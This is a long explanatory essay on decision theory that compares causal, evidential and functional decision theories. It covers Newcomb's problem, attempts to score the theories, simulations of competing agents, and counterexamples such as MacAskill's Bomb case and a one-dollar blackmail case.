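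Judging single acts and judging whole policies give different answers when somebody responds to the policy, and also when you can't trust yourself. Meacham gives the example of an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere at the local bar but expects that she will start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so under his theory she should go, even though she thinks she will probably drink. This is a serious fault in a theory meant to make people successful, and Meacham admits that it has counterintuitive results of its own.

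Greene tests the theory by whether it has people take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem. He thinks the evidential version fails the second test, because not smoking is still good news from the standpoint of someone with no evidence. The causal version passes that test but has trouble with Newcomb's problem. Suppose a nearly perfect predictor made her forecast at noon on July 1, 2017. Binding yourself to take one box gains you $999,000 if the forecast is still to come and loses you $1,000 if it has already happened, so it is worth doing only if there is more than a 0.1% chance that noon on July 1 is still in the future. Greene doubts that this chance has a value for someone who has no evidence about anything, including the date. Even if it does, you could push it below 0.1% by moving the forecast closer to the beginning of time.

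Isaacs and Levinstein list cohesive decision theory among the theories that agree with EDT about Newcomb's problem. That is right for the evidential version, but Greene's argument casts doubt on whether it is right for the causal version.

In his dissertation, Greene had proposed "inceptive maximization", under which you follow the plan that would have maximized expected value at the beginning. By 2018 he was suggesting that FDT might solve the timing problem, because it doesn't depend on when anything happened. His own method does depend on timing, because it starts the experiment when an agent can adopt a decision theory and counts only later effects. If the predictor made her forecast before you were born, no theory you adopt can have influenced it. One-boxers would still be richer on average, but in Greene's view the experiment would now be testing whatever process produced the agents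 rather than how rationally they decide.

This is an awkward place to draw the line. Whether you should take one box would depend on whether the predictor made her forecast the day before your birth or some years after it, even if the boxes, your information and her reliability were the same. The view is consistent, but people drawn to one-boxing don't usually treat the date of the forecast as relevant.

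### Keeping both verdicts

MacAskill accepts that ways of choosing are worth judging, but he doesn't use those judgments to decide which acts are rational. He starts from a distinction common in moral philosophy, between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. The criterion for winning at chess is checkmating the opponent first. A player who thought about nothing else would play badly, so players use rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Likewise, utilitarians think the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, but most people would do more good by being kind to their friends and almost never lying than by trying to calculate the effects of everything they do.

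In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares mix the two up. Sometimes they say that people who follow FDT do better over their lives, sometimes that FDT does best on average when someone faces a problem repeatedly, and sometimes that it earns more "in expectation" without saying whose expectation they mean. He thinks they are mostly looking for the best procedure to run over a lifetime. CDT and EDT are meant as criteria for acts, so on this reading FDT doesn't compete with them.

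MacAskill adds that none of the three is the best procedure. No human brain could do the calculations, and he is glad that he uses quick rules of thumb instead. The best procedure also depends on the world you live in. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that it would be great news to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill replies that if people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope that his daughter followed anything else. Yudkowsky and Soares can dismiss that example as unfair, but they can't so easily dismiss the point about calculation, because nobody can get better results from a theory that nobody can run.

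MacAskill's own proposal is "global expected utility theory", which says that the right act, character, motive, set of rules or anything else you can evaluate is whichever one maximizes expected utility. He favours the causal version and illustrates it with the prisoner's dilemma. In the form Andreou uses, two bank robbers each face two years in prison for illegal possession of a firearm. Either can give evidence that adds ten years to his partner's sentence and takes one year off his own. Giving evidence shortens a robber's own sentence by a year whatever his partner does, but if both do it, each serves eleven years instead of two.

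Under global CDT, giving evidence is the right act for a robber who cares only about his own sentence. But the right kind of person for him to be can still be someone who keeps quiet, because other people can often tell what he is like and will deal with him again only if they trust him. A rational agent may therefore have good reason to make herself someone who acts irrationally, as Parfit did when he took the drug. People sometimes call this "rational irrationality", but MacAskill rejects the phrase because it suggests that the same thing is both rational and irrational, when it is the disposition that is rational and the resulting act that is irrational.

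A pragmatist will object that this doesn't help somebody who is standing in front of the boxes and has to choose. MacAskill can answer that she should take both, since she is choosing an act. But a causal theorist judges dispositions by their effects too, and a disposition has no effect on a forecast already made, a difficulty that also troubled Gauthier. If you first hear about the predictor when you walk into the room, becoming a one-boxer at that point only costs you $1,000, so by global CDT you should now be a two-boxer and take both boxes. The verdicts on the act and the disposition differ only if you judge the disposition from an earlier time.

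Andreou similarly thinks that the contrast between judging actions and judging ways of deliberating may be too simple, because what someone is doing at a given moment usually extends beyond that moment and depends partly on their plans and dispositions. She proposes a contrast between judging things as wholes and judging them through time. She thinks that actions and ways of deliberating won't get conflicting answers if you judge both as wholes or both through time. On this view, the sides disagree about how much of a life to judge at once. In the toxin puzzle, for instance, intending to drink and then drinking is an excellent bargain as a whole, but not stage by stage.

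### Where to intervene

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran has a classification that allows more than two answers. He sorts Newcomb-like problems by their payoffs and by the causal structure that links the act to the state of the world. Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, for instance, can have the same payoffs but differ in causal structure. He sorts decision theories by what you imagine changing when you apply them. A causal theorist imagines changing the act, but you could also imagine changing the agent's character or the algorithm she runs.

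Suppose the two bank robbers are exact copies who run the same algorithm. If you imagine changing only one robber's act, his partner's act stays the same, and giving evidence saves him a year. If you imagine changing the algorithm, both robbers' acts change together, and keeping quiet means two years each instead of eleven. Easwaran allows that several points of intervention may all matter to rationality and may conflict. In a Reddit question-and-answer session, *I'm Kenny Easwaran, philosopher working on formal epistemology, decision theory*, he mentions a 2015 podcast on which he discussed what he calls a "tragedy" of rationality. MacAskill sees less of a tragedy here, since he thinks different things deserve different verdicts.

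Easwaran applied this to FDT in July 2026, in a comment on a blog post by Elias Schmied. He wrote that CDT and FDT are both right but answer different questions, CDT about the rational act and FDT about the rational algorithm. In his view, Newcomb problems show that the rational algorithm doesn't produce the rational act, though people naturally expect it to. He compared this to the conflict between utilitarians who judge acts and utilitarians who judge rules.

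The other side rejected this settlement. Schmied replied that defenders of FDT make the stranger claim that the act which looks irrational at the time is the correct one. Yudkowsky also objected, writing that under FDT you decide the output of a fixed algorithm, rather than swapping one algorithm for another.

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem made her forecast before you were born. Neither your act nor any theory you adopt later affects that forecast, so a causal theorist will favour taking both boxes, whether judging acts or theories. An FDT agent still takes one box if the predictor made her forecast by modelling the agent's decision procedure. So FDT can't just be the result of asking which theory would be best to adopt. It also answers the question CDT addresses, which is what to do now. Separating acts from algorithms doesn't resolve the two theories' disagreement about what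 would happen if you chose differently.

### From the best theory to the rational act

Judging acts separately from theories helps clarify the disagreement between Greene and the causalists, who can agree about the result of every experiment. Taking both boxes is the better act, but a theory that leads you to take one is the better theory to have adopted before the prediction is made. This explains why arguments about dominance don't persuade one-boxers and arguments about average winnings don't persuade two-boxers, since the former are sound about acts and the latter about theories.

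Greene and causalists still disagree about which result determines what it is rational to do. Greene thinks the rational act is the one that the most successful theory recommends, while causalists think it is the one with the best expected effects. No further experiment could settle this, because they disagree about what the experiments are for. Schwarz points out the same step from success to rationality in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he describes Yudkowsky and Soares as measuring the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. Someone can agree that the pattern is good for the agent and still doubt that every act in it is rational, as Chappell does in the case where Joe ignores Tom's last threat.

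MacAskill compares views like Greene's to the philosopher Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism, which judges rules by their consequences but judges acts by whether they follow the best rules. On this view, an act can be right even when breaking the rule would have done more good. But if a rule is justified by its results, it is hard to see why you should follow it when you know that doing so will make things worse. MacAskill raises the same objection, with much higher stakes, in his case of a bomb in one of two boxes.

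A pragmatist can answer this objection better than most rule-consequentialists can. Someone who would break the rule when breaking it would do better never really had the rule, and a good predictor would have noticed. A person who plans to take the second box at the last minute therefore can't get the benefits of being a one-boxer. This is a good reason to be someone who won't make exceptions. But once in every hundred games, the predictor gets a one-boxer wrong. She opens an empty box and forgoes $1,000, and her only defence is that her choice came from the best rule.

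## Can decision theories be scored on a neutral test?

A one-boxer who opens an empty box and says she followed the best rule needs some way to rank rules. Caspar Oesterheld argues in *The Lack of Performance Metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.* that no ranking is neutral, including the obvious one of giving followers of different theories the same problems and seeing who ends up with the most. People would have to be able to accept a neutral score before they picked a theory, but CDT and EDT already define the expected value of an act differently. Each theory therefore supplies its own score, and anyone who follows the theory automatically does best by that score.

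A program that scores decision theories has to define the score, and supporters of different theories would define it differently. In *Found Paper*, LessWrong user the gears to ascension (2023) asked for opinions on a simulation of competing theories. A commenter, jacob_cannell, pointed out that you first need a function that takes an environment and a decision algorithm and returns a number. The best algorithm is then the one with the highest number. jacob_cannell thought it obvious that the number should be the expected utility of an act given that you do it, and that EDT therefore wins. But a causalist would calculate the number using P(S | do(A)), and CDT would win.

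### Weighting the problems

Suppose we ignore this and just count money. The contestants face a mix of Newcomb problems, with a 99% accurate predictor, and smoking lesion problems, in which smoking is worth $1,000. The causalists take both boxes and smoke. The evidentialists take one box and, if they don't use the tickle defence, don't smoke.

In Newcomb's problem, the evidentialists average $990,000 and the causalists $11,000, a lead of $979,000 for EDT. In the lesion problem, nobody's theory affects their arteries, so cancer is equally common in both groups, and the causalists are ahead by the $1,000 that smoking is worth. If *n* is the share of Newcomb problems in the mixture, EDT comes out ahead overall when

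*n* × $979,000 > (1 − *n*) × $1,000

which means when *n* is more than 1 in 980. With ten Newcomb problems among 10,000, the average causalist finishes $200,000 ahead. Replace one more lesion problem with a Newcomb problem, and the average evidentialist finishes $780,000 ahead. The stakes matter as much as the frequencies. If smoking were worth $100,000, EDT would need more than about 1 Newcomb problem in 11.

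So the winner depends on how often each problem comes up, which neither theory specifies. You could try to count the problems people really face, but you would still have to choose what counts as success. A causalist would hold the contents of the box fixed, as she holds the lesion fixed, and find that her choice was worth $1,000 more in every problem of either kind. An evidentialist would measure each choice by how good the news of it is, which makes refraining from smoking worth as much as one-boxing.

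| What the score measures | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Ahead over the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wealth of a theory's followers | EDT by $979,000 | CDT by $1,000 | EDT, if more than 1 in 980 is a Newcomb problem |
| Effects, with boxes and lesions held fixed | CDT by $1,000 | CDT by $1,000 | CDT, always |
| Value of the choice as news | EDT by $979,000 | EDT by $979,000 | EDT, always |

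Scoring decision theories by average wealth favors FDT. The score can seem impartial between CDT and EDT, because EDT does better in Newcomb's problem and CDT in the smoking problem. But FDT recommends taking one box and smoking, and an agent who does both ends up richer on average than a follower of either theory over any mixture of the two problems.

### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT appears to do better than its rivals in fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the problem at hand. Greene has a similar requirement, theory-extensionality: two theories that lead to the same choices must get the same results, regardless of their names or how they arrive at those choices.

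In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects that Yudkowsky and Soares can't define this class of problems and don't explain why it is the interesting one. He also thinks the claim begs the question, because the theories disagree about what "expected utility" means, and claiming that one of them gets more of it can't settle that disagreement.

The informal definition has the same trouble, because it requires the outcome to *depend* only on the agent's behaviour. A causalist can say that Newcomb's problem fails this test, because the payoff also depends on a forecast that the agent's behaviour doesn't affect. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that the forecast itself depends on the agent's behaviour, because the predictor modelled it. But FDT counts this kind of dependence and CDT doesn't. Greene's version avoids the word "depend" and is clearer, but it only guarantees that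 nobody loses money because of a theory's name.

Neither version of the fairness condition helps decide how much weight each problem should get. Yudkowsky and Soares count both Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion as fair, so a test limited to fair problems can contain them in any proportion. Fairness would be enough only if one theory did at least as well as every rival in every fair problem, on a score that the rivals' defenders accepted.

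### Scoring a policy in advance

In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski says there is a precise way to score decision theories, and that Yudkowsky and Soares should have given it. By his standard, a theory does well if the policy it recommends has the highest expected utility according to the prior, meaning the probabilities that define the problem before the agent observes anything. UDT picks that policy by design, and Demski thinks FDT is meant to do the same.

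An example from the discussion started by the gears to ascension shows how much this changes. A perfect predictor has put either $1 or $100 in a transparent box, and you can take the money or leave it. If she foresaw that you would take $1 on seeing it, she put in $1 with 99% probability and $100 with 1% probability. If she foresaw that you would leave the $1, she put in $100 with 99% probability and $1 with 1% probability. An evidentialist takes the money in either case and averages 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $100 = $1.99. An FDT agent would leave $1 but take $100, and averages 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $0 = $99.

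But jacob_cannell would score the agents only after they see the money. Once you see $1, taking it gets you a dollar and leaving it gets you nothing. By this standard, EDT does best when you see $1 and no worse when you see $100, and it would also tell you to bind yourself before looking if you could. Another commenter compared this to preferring a bet that wins on a six to one that wins on any other number, because the first bet does better when the die lands on six.

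The comparison is good if the agent knew about the game beforehand. But suppose she first hears the rules when the dollar is already in front of her. Before that, she had no reason to expect this game rather than one with the rules reversed, or one in which the predictor punishes people who leave money behind. jacob_cannell argued that if we score her by what she believed then, we have to average over all those games too, and it is no longer clear that leaving the dollar pays. We get $99 only by using the probabilities in the puzzle, which she may never have held.

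Demski argues that a decision problem should always come with a well-specified way of putting agents into it, which he calls a "construction". We then score agents on how well they handle the whole construction, including the parts they don't see. He models constructions as single-player extensive-form games, which are trees with branches for chance events and for the player's moves. A policy gives one move for each situation the player can recognize, and its score is its average payoff over the whole tree. Game theorists usually also require a policy to be the best one from each later point onward. Demski drops that requirement, which leaves UDT. He adds that these games need no separate rule about fairness, because the trees cannot represent a predictor who pays people for their theory.

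This is a proper definition, at least for the games it covers. Demski says it doesn't address games with several players or uncertainty about logic. MacAskill objects that nobody would guess this criterion from the paper on FDT, which never mentions it, and that it isn't a compelling way to choose between theories. Demski comes close to explaining why the other side won't accept it when he writes that the prior is of primary importance for FDT but has no importance for CDT and EDT, so the two sides don't even mean the same thing by a decision problem. A causalist looking at the dollar thinks the rest of the tree is irrelevant to her choice. Demski's score is precise but not neutral, because it comes from FDT's side of the dispute.

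Demski does argue for an asymmetry between the theories, based on Skyrms's question of whether a theory's followers would choose it again. He says that in many of the cases Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, followers of CDT and EDT would by their own standards switch to FDT for later problems, while an FDT agent would keep FDT. Causalists can reply, as Parfit did, that a true theory can be a bad one to follow. It is also easy for a theory to endorse itself, since even a rule that says "never abandon this rule" does so, and Demski allows that FDT may not be the only theory that passes.

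### Letting the theories compete

If arguments about scoring always lead back to the theories, an appealing alternative is to have the theories compete directly. The early LessWrong post *How can we compare decision theories?* explains why people wanted a method of comparison. New theories were appearing because CDT seemed to get particular cases wrong, but Yudkowsky had a list of cases that his own theory got wrong too.

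Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, built such a contest as a computer simulation, hoping to dissolve some of the philosophical questions about what rationality is. A population of agents plays a game many times. At the end of each generation, the program copies 1% of the agents and removes 1%. High earners are more likely to be copied, and low earners are more likely to be removed. The program also changes 0.1% of the agents to a random type. Topper ran three games, each with its own population.

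The first was a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma with 10,000 agents, who met in random pairs 100 times a generation. Two players who cooperated got 7 each, and two who defected got 4 each. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1. A third of the agents always defected, as CDT recommends, a third always cooperated, and a third followed FDT. Before choosing, each player received a signal of the other's type, which was right 90% of the time.

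An FDT agent who gets the signal "FDT" assumes that another FDT agent with the same signal will do whatever she does. If she defects on the other two signals, cooperating on this one earns her 6.16 on average and defecting earns her 4.30. So she cooperates with agents that look like her and defects against everyone else. In the first generation, FDT agents earn an average of 6.8, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and FDT takes over the population over the course of 750 generations.

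Topper then varied the signal's accuracy. When it was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents never found it worthwhile to cooperate, so they behaved exactly like defectors and spread no faster. At about 65% they eventually came to dominate. They also did well in six runs with random payoffs. When defectors began with a large majority, FDT agents still won, but only because mutation kept adding more of them until there were enough to find each other. Without mutation, the defectors kept a majority of about nine to one.

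The second game was the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with 3,000 agents split evenly between FDT and CDT. The prizes were 10,000 and 1,000, and the predictor was right 99% of the time. FDT agents averaged 9,910 and CDT agents 1,100. FDT spread so fast that the result after 200 generations was the same even if the whole population had started with CDT. Topper also tried six runs with random prizes and a random accuracy above 50%, and FDT quickly dominated in three of them. It doesn't always dominate because, with accuracy *p*, an agent disposed to leave the small prize does better on average only if the large prize is more than *p* ÷ (2*p* − 1) times as big. At 60% accuracy, it has to be more than three times as big. When the large prize is too small, FDT agents take both prizes too, and the two theories tie.

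In the last game, players picked a number from 0 to 100 and tried to guess two-thirds of the average. Some agents guessed at random. FDT agents assumed that other FDT agents would make the same guess they did, while CDT agents ignored other CDT agents when they estimated the average. With equal numbers of all three types, CDT agents guess 23.68, and FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly two-thirds of the expected average. The population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT.

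We can learn little about CDT from this last result. Believing that your guess doesn't influence other people's guesses is no reason to leave those guesses out of your estimate, and Topper admits that the causalists' behaviour is "perhaps rather shallow". If the causalists had predicted one another correctly, everyone who wasn't guessing at random would have chosen 20 and done equally well.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a better test, but its result depends on who else is playing. No type in it could defect while usually sending the FDT signal. Such a mimic would earn 9.4 on average against an FDT agent, compared with the 6.7 that FDT agents earn from each other. It would spread until the FDT agents, who know how common each type is, stopped cooperating. Topper also left out EDT because of its problems and unpopularity. An evidentialist would treat her own cooperation as evidence that a similar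 opponent will cooperate, so she might have done as well as FDT here. In the transparent game, she would have taken both prizes and had the same result as the causalists.

Predicting or resembling other players also matters in all three games. Since Topper ran them separately, the results don't show how the theories would do in a population that faced all of them, or faced them only occasionally among ordinary choices. If you put evidentialists and causalists into a world of Newcomb and smoking lesion problems, and let them reproduce in proportion to their winnings, which group grows will again depend on whether more than 1 problem in 980 is a Newcomb problem. A simulation can only show which theory does better in the mixture of problems the programmer chose.

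The programmer also decides which results count toward reproduction. In the transparent game, Topper counted the winnings of everyone who played, including those who found the large prize missing. If the program had compared only agents who saw both boxes full, as Schwarz would, causalists would have won. A causalist can therefore accept that the other agents take over the population without conceding that any of them chose well.

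### Are they scoring the same agent?

Sylvester Kollin has another reason for rejecting the scores. On Kollin's analysis, a decision theory has to specify whether acts matter as causes or as evidence, and whether to judge them by your present beliefs or by the beliefs you began with. FDT and CDT also differ on what an agent is, which isn't really a question of decision theory. A typical causalist takes you to be a particular physical thing, while in FDT you are in effect an algorithm, present wherever it runs.

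FDT seems to outperform CDT when exact copies play the Prisoner's Dilemma, because its followers cooperate. Kollin argues that the whole difference comes from FDT counting the other player as you. On this view, FDT treats the game as a problem for one chooser with two bodies, while CDT treats it as a problem for two choosers, so we have no common measure for comparing their results. Kollin likens this to comparing two utilitarian theories that differ only about which beings are conscious. They will recommend different actions, but we can't learn anything about ethics from that difference.

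Kollin invents "genetic decision theory", in which an agent is a set of genes, to show that good results can't justify a view of what you are. Identical twins would then be a single agent. They would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and, by the theory's own standard, outperform CDT, even though nobody thinks that we are our genes.

The argument also affects the smoking lesion problem. An evidentialist who thinks of herself as an algorithm can reason that she would be smoking because her theory recommends it. The statistics come from people who smoked for other reasons, so they don't apply to her, and she can smoke. CDT would then lose its only advantage in average wealth, though neither theory's way of calculating expected value has changed.

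Commenters replied that we can test such views by their predictions. Real twins sometimes choose differently, so a follower of genetic decision theory who cooperated would sometimes find that her twin had defected. We can show that she was wrong to expect the same choice by watching what twins do. By the same test, someone who predicts that two copies of a program will give the same answer is right. Demski goes further in the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, suggesting that a robot playing against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to infer that it controls the copy than to work out that the two are running on separate computers.

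Kollin agrees that the genetic view is a bad one and that accuracy is the right test. But then FDT's view of agents has to be defended by its accuracy, and the extra winnings are irrelevant. Accuracy probably can't settle the dispute either, because a causalist can correctly predict that her copy will do the same as she does. She can know that there is a copy of her in the predictor's head and still not credit her choice with what the copy does, because she doesn't cause it. Since she already expects the two of them to act alike, observing that they do wouldn't refute her.

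MacAskill thinks there may be no fact about whether two things run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign whenever ours wouldn't and leaves it out whenever ours would. The two machines compute different things if the sign means what it means to us, but the same thing in different notation if it means the opposite there. A commenter answered that we can use whichever interpretation is relevant to the problem, since a simulation of you that outputs "une boîte" has plainly chosen one box. That seems good enough for a predictor who runs a copy of you, but it helps less with one who has only noticed that people like you tend to take one box. In the discussion on *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, a commenter raises a further difficulty for humans. An AI that knows its own source code could at least ask what follows logically from that code producing a certain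 output, but people don't know theirs.

### If there is no best theory

The post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* concludes that there is no fact about which decision theory is better. On this view, we can argue about decision theories as programmers argue about languages, but we shouldn't expect to discover the right one as chemists discovered the structure of benzene. Computer scientists likewise have several formal models of computation and don't ask which is the true one.

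Its argument is that "better" has too many meanings. The post lists eight, including these:

- If a miracle made an agent depart from its programming at the moment of choice, which choice would turn out better? A predictor can't have foreseen the miracle, so taking both boxes wins, and so does CDT.
- Which actual agents do better, those who mostly choose what EDT recommends or those who mostly choose what CDT recommends? Here EDT wins, more or less by definition.
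- Which agents do better if the miracle happens earlier, when something fixes their programming? That depends on what the predictors they meet respond to.
- Which programmers produce more successful agents? This can have a different answer again, for instance if a predictor punishes agents for what their programmers believed.

The post argues that once you specify which question you mean, there is nothing left to debate. If you don't specify it, your intuitions won't settle the matter, because a predictable agent was never going to act differently. The post compares her to someone falling past the fifth floor of the Empire State Building. A theory that told him to float to the ground would beat all its rivals if he could choose to float.

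Decision theorists can fairly reply that people do take both boxes, whereas nobody floats. One commenter on *Decision Theory Anti-realism* also thought the post gave up too early. Before modern chemistry, metalworkers, cooks and alchemists each had ways of thinking about materials that worked for some purposes, and it might have seemed that none was best until chemists found a far better one. Decision theorists have already had successes of this kind with probability theory and expected utility, so they may have more. Another commenter answered that the comparison works if the aim is to build useful agents, as chemists make useful materials, but that most people in these debates seem to be looking for a fact about rationality itself.

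The lack of a neutral test doesn't prove that there is no fact about which decision theory is right. Someone who thinks that the future will be unlike the past can also rate her own method best, because it has always failed before and she therefore expects it to succeed. Few people conclude that her expectations are as good as anyone else's. But she and her critics disagree about what will happen tomorrow, whereas one-boxers and two-boxers expect the same results. A realist has to believe that something beyond the results makes one of them right, and the most likely candidates are the general principles about preference and supposition that defenders of CDT already appeal to.

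If the anti-realist is right, "rational agents should win" is like advice to use the best programming language, which you can't follow until you know what the program is for. Once the goal is specified, you can still use the slogan to identify mistakes. If someone wants the agents she builds to have the highest average winnings against predictors who will study them, she fails by her own standard if she builds two-boxers. But Yudkowsky could no longer use the slogan to show that Rachel was irrational to take the $1,000.

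## Should an agent follow a winning policy in a case where it loses?

Even after you have decided what you want, agreed on a score, and found the policy with the highest average, you may end up in a situation where following that policy will plainly make things worse. A one-boxer who opens an empty box learns of her loss only after she has chosen, but in other cases she would see the loss coming while she could still avoid it.

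### Bomb

MacAskill gives an extreme example, Bomb, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left is free but contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated you to find out which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she expected you to take Right, and left it empty if she expected you to take Left. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. Her note explains that she expected you to take Right, so she put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe and nobody will ever predict your actions again, so you have no reputation to protect.

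Under FDT, you should take Left and burn, because taking Left is the better policy when judged before the predictor makes her forecast. If your policy is to take Left even when you can see a bomb in it, she will almost certainly foresee this and leave the box empty, and you will pay nothing. You burn only if she makes a mistake, which has a one in a trillion trillion chance. If burning to death is as bad for you as losing $1 trillion, your average loss is a trillionth of a dollar. If your policy is to take Right when you see a bomb in Left, she will almost certainly put one there, and you will lose $100. Taking Right would be the better policy only if burning to death were worse for you than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

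Once you have seen the bomb, taking Left costs you $1 trillion and taking Right costs you $100. According to both CDT and EDT, you should take Right.

MacAskill bases a general principle on this, called Guaranteed Payoffs. If you are certain what state the world is in and how much utility each act would bring, you should choose the act that brings the most. He thinks every plausible decision theory must respect this principle, because you don't need a theory of expected utility when nothing is uncertain. One might object that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything. MacAskill replies that you are certain of whatever counts as your evidence, and that he could state a similar principle for people who are nearly certain.

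One commenter on MacAskill's post suspected that people were reacting to the horrible death and the tiny probability, and suggested using a $1,000 fine and a less accurate predictor instead. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average and a policy of taking Right costs $99. But an agent who can see the fine in Left would still lose $1,000 by following the better policy, and only $100 by taking Right.

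Another commenter said that if you ever saw such a bomb, you had probably been misinformed about the predictor. If you had thought there was one chance in a billion that the predictor was a fraud who put a bomb in Left for everybody, a policy of taking Left would lose $1,000 on average. An FDT agent would then pay the $100 like anyone else. The agent would take Left and burn only if she put the chance of such a fraud below one in ten billion, and nobody should be that confident about a stranger's note. Bomb therefore shows what FDT requires of someone who has the beliefs in the story, but not that it would lead real people to kill themselves.

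### What did the simulation see?

Wei Dai, who devised UDT, pointed out in the comments that MacAskill's description omits an important detail, whether the simulated version of you saw a bomb.

Suppose the predictor's simulation of you saw an empty Left box. It would have taken Left, so the predictor would have put no bomb in the real one. If you now see a bomb, she must have made a mistake, and how you respond to bombs did not affect her prediction. The best policy is then to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left contains a bomb, so UDT gives the same answer as MacAskill.

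The theories disagree only if the simulation saw a bomb too. In that case, you can't tell whether you are the real person or the simulation. Some defenders of FDT think this is a reason to take Left, because if you are the simulation, taking Left gets the real person an empty box. But Dai noticed that this works only if you care about the real person. Suppose you care only about yourself, whichever of the two you are. If you are the simulation, you will stop existing as soon as you choose, so the choice doesn't matter to you. If you are real, taking Left will kill you. So you should take Right. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is you. Dai thinks humans plausibly have such values, and that they may partly explain MacAskill's intuition.

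Someone answered that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to take Left before she opened her eyes. Dai agreed, but imagined her replying that she hadn't bound herself, so it was now rational for her to take Right. He wasn't sure how to answer her, unless her selfish values could be shown to be mistaken. So Dai, who invented UDT, thinks MacAskill's argument works against applying the theory to people with selfish values.

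The blogger Bentham's Bulldog rejects the appeal to simulations in a June 2026 essay, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. He says he knows he isn't the simulation, because he is conscious and we can stipulate that it isn't. Some commenters on MacAskill's post doubt that anyone could model a conscious person so accurately without creating another conscious person. But the predictor may not need a simulation. If she could forecast your choice by studying your diaries, you would have no reason to wonder whether you were inside her model, and FDT might still require you to take Left.

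### Transparent boxes and a one-dollar blackmail

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, leaving the $1,000 behind also violates Guaranteed Payoffs. With a 99% accurate predictor, it is a much better policy beforehand, but once you can see the million, it gets you $1,000 less than taking both boxes.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz gives a case closer to Bomb. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and he avoids threatening people who won't. You are certain you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing won't deter anyone.

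Suppose that ruin is as bad for you as losing $1 million, and that the blackmailer misjudges one person in a billion. A policy of refusing then costs you a tenth of a cent on average, while a policy of paying costs almost exactly $1. But once he has threatened you, refusing costs $1 million and paying costs $1. Refusing is the better policy only because he is so reliable, and FDT would also recommend paying if he misjudged more than about one person in a million.

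| Case | Policy | Average result beforehand | Result once you see your situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | Take Left | Lose a trillionth of a dollar | Lose $1 trillion |
| Bomb | Take Right | Lose $100 | Lose $100 |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Leave the $1,000 | Gain $990,010 | Gain $1,000,000 |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Take both | Gain $11,000 | Gain $1,001,000 |
| Blackmail | Refuse | Lose a tenth of a cent | Lose $1 million |
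| Blackmail | Pay | Lose $1 | Lose $1 |

Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay the blackmailer the dollar. A defender of FDT replies that people who refuse are hardly ever blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that could be relevant when you *are* being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He admits that this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

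FDT is easier to defend in the transparent boxes case than in the other two. An agent who leaves the $1,000 has the million in front of her, and she probably has it because she is the sort of person who leaves the $1,000. You could think of the $1,000 as the price of the million. In Bomb and the blackmail case, the policy was supposed to keep the agent out of the situation she is now in. It has failed, so she takes the loss and gets nothing in return.

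### Does it matter how you got there?

Demski holds that a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it. In his view, the predictor's error rate is part of Bomb, so you should also count the cases where she leaves the box empty. MacAskill's own description implies that people who would take Left will almost never see a bomb.

If there were no predictor, and Left would kill you while Right would cost $100, an FDT agent would pay. For CDT and EDT, removing the predictor changes nothing, because the acts still have the same results. Schwarz also thinks that how you came to face a choice usually doesn't affect which option you should take.

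Demski compares MacAskill to a gambler who loses a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour and then complains that it no longer looks rational. Another commenter, Vaniver, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares him to someone who calls airline passengers morons for boarding a plane that crashed. These are good replies to anyone who thinks a bad result proves a policy was bad. But the gambler has already lost and the passengers can't get off, whereas you can still take Right. A better comparison is a passenger on a burning plane that is still at the gate with its door open. Her reasons for boarding were excellent, but they don't justify staying on the plane now.

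A defender of FDT can answer that in Bomb, people face a bomb because they are willing to take Right, whereas passengers' willingness to leave a plane doesn't cause it to catch fire. This is true, and it explains why you should want to be someone who would take Left. But the critic argues that wanting to be that person can no longer help you.

Vaniver also has a less gruesome counterexample to Guaranteed Payoffs. A good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin. You win $2 if you call it correctly and owe $1 if you don't, though nobody can force you to pay. He pays winners only if he predicts that they would have paid up if they had lost. People who pay their losses average 50 cents a bet, while people who refuse to pay get nothing. But once you have lost, you are certain that paying will leave you a dollar poorer, so by Guaranteed Payoffs you should refuse.

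Other commenters mention Parfit's hitchhiker, who is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to town only if he can see that she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive. Once she is in town, paying gets her nothing, so she won't pay if she follows Guaranteed Payoffs, and a driver who can see this will leave her in the desert.

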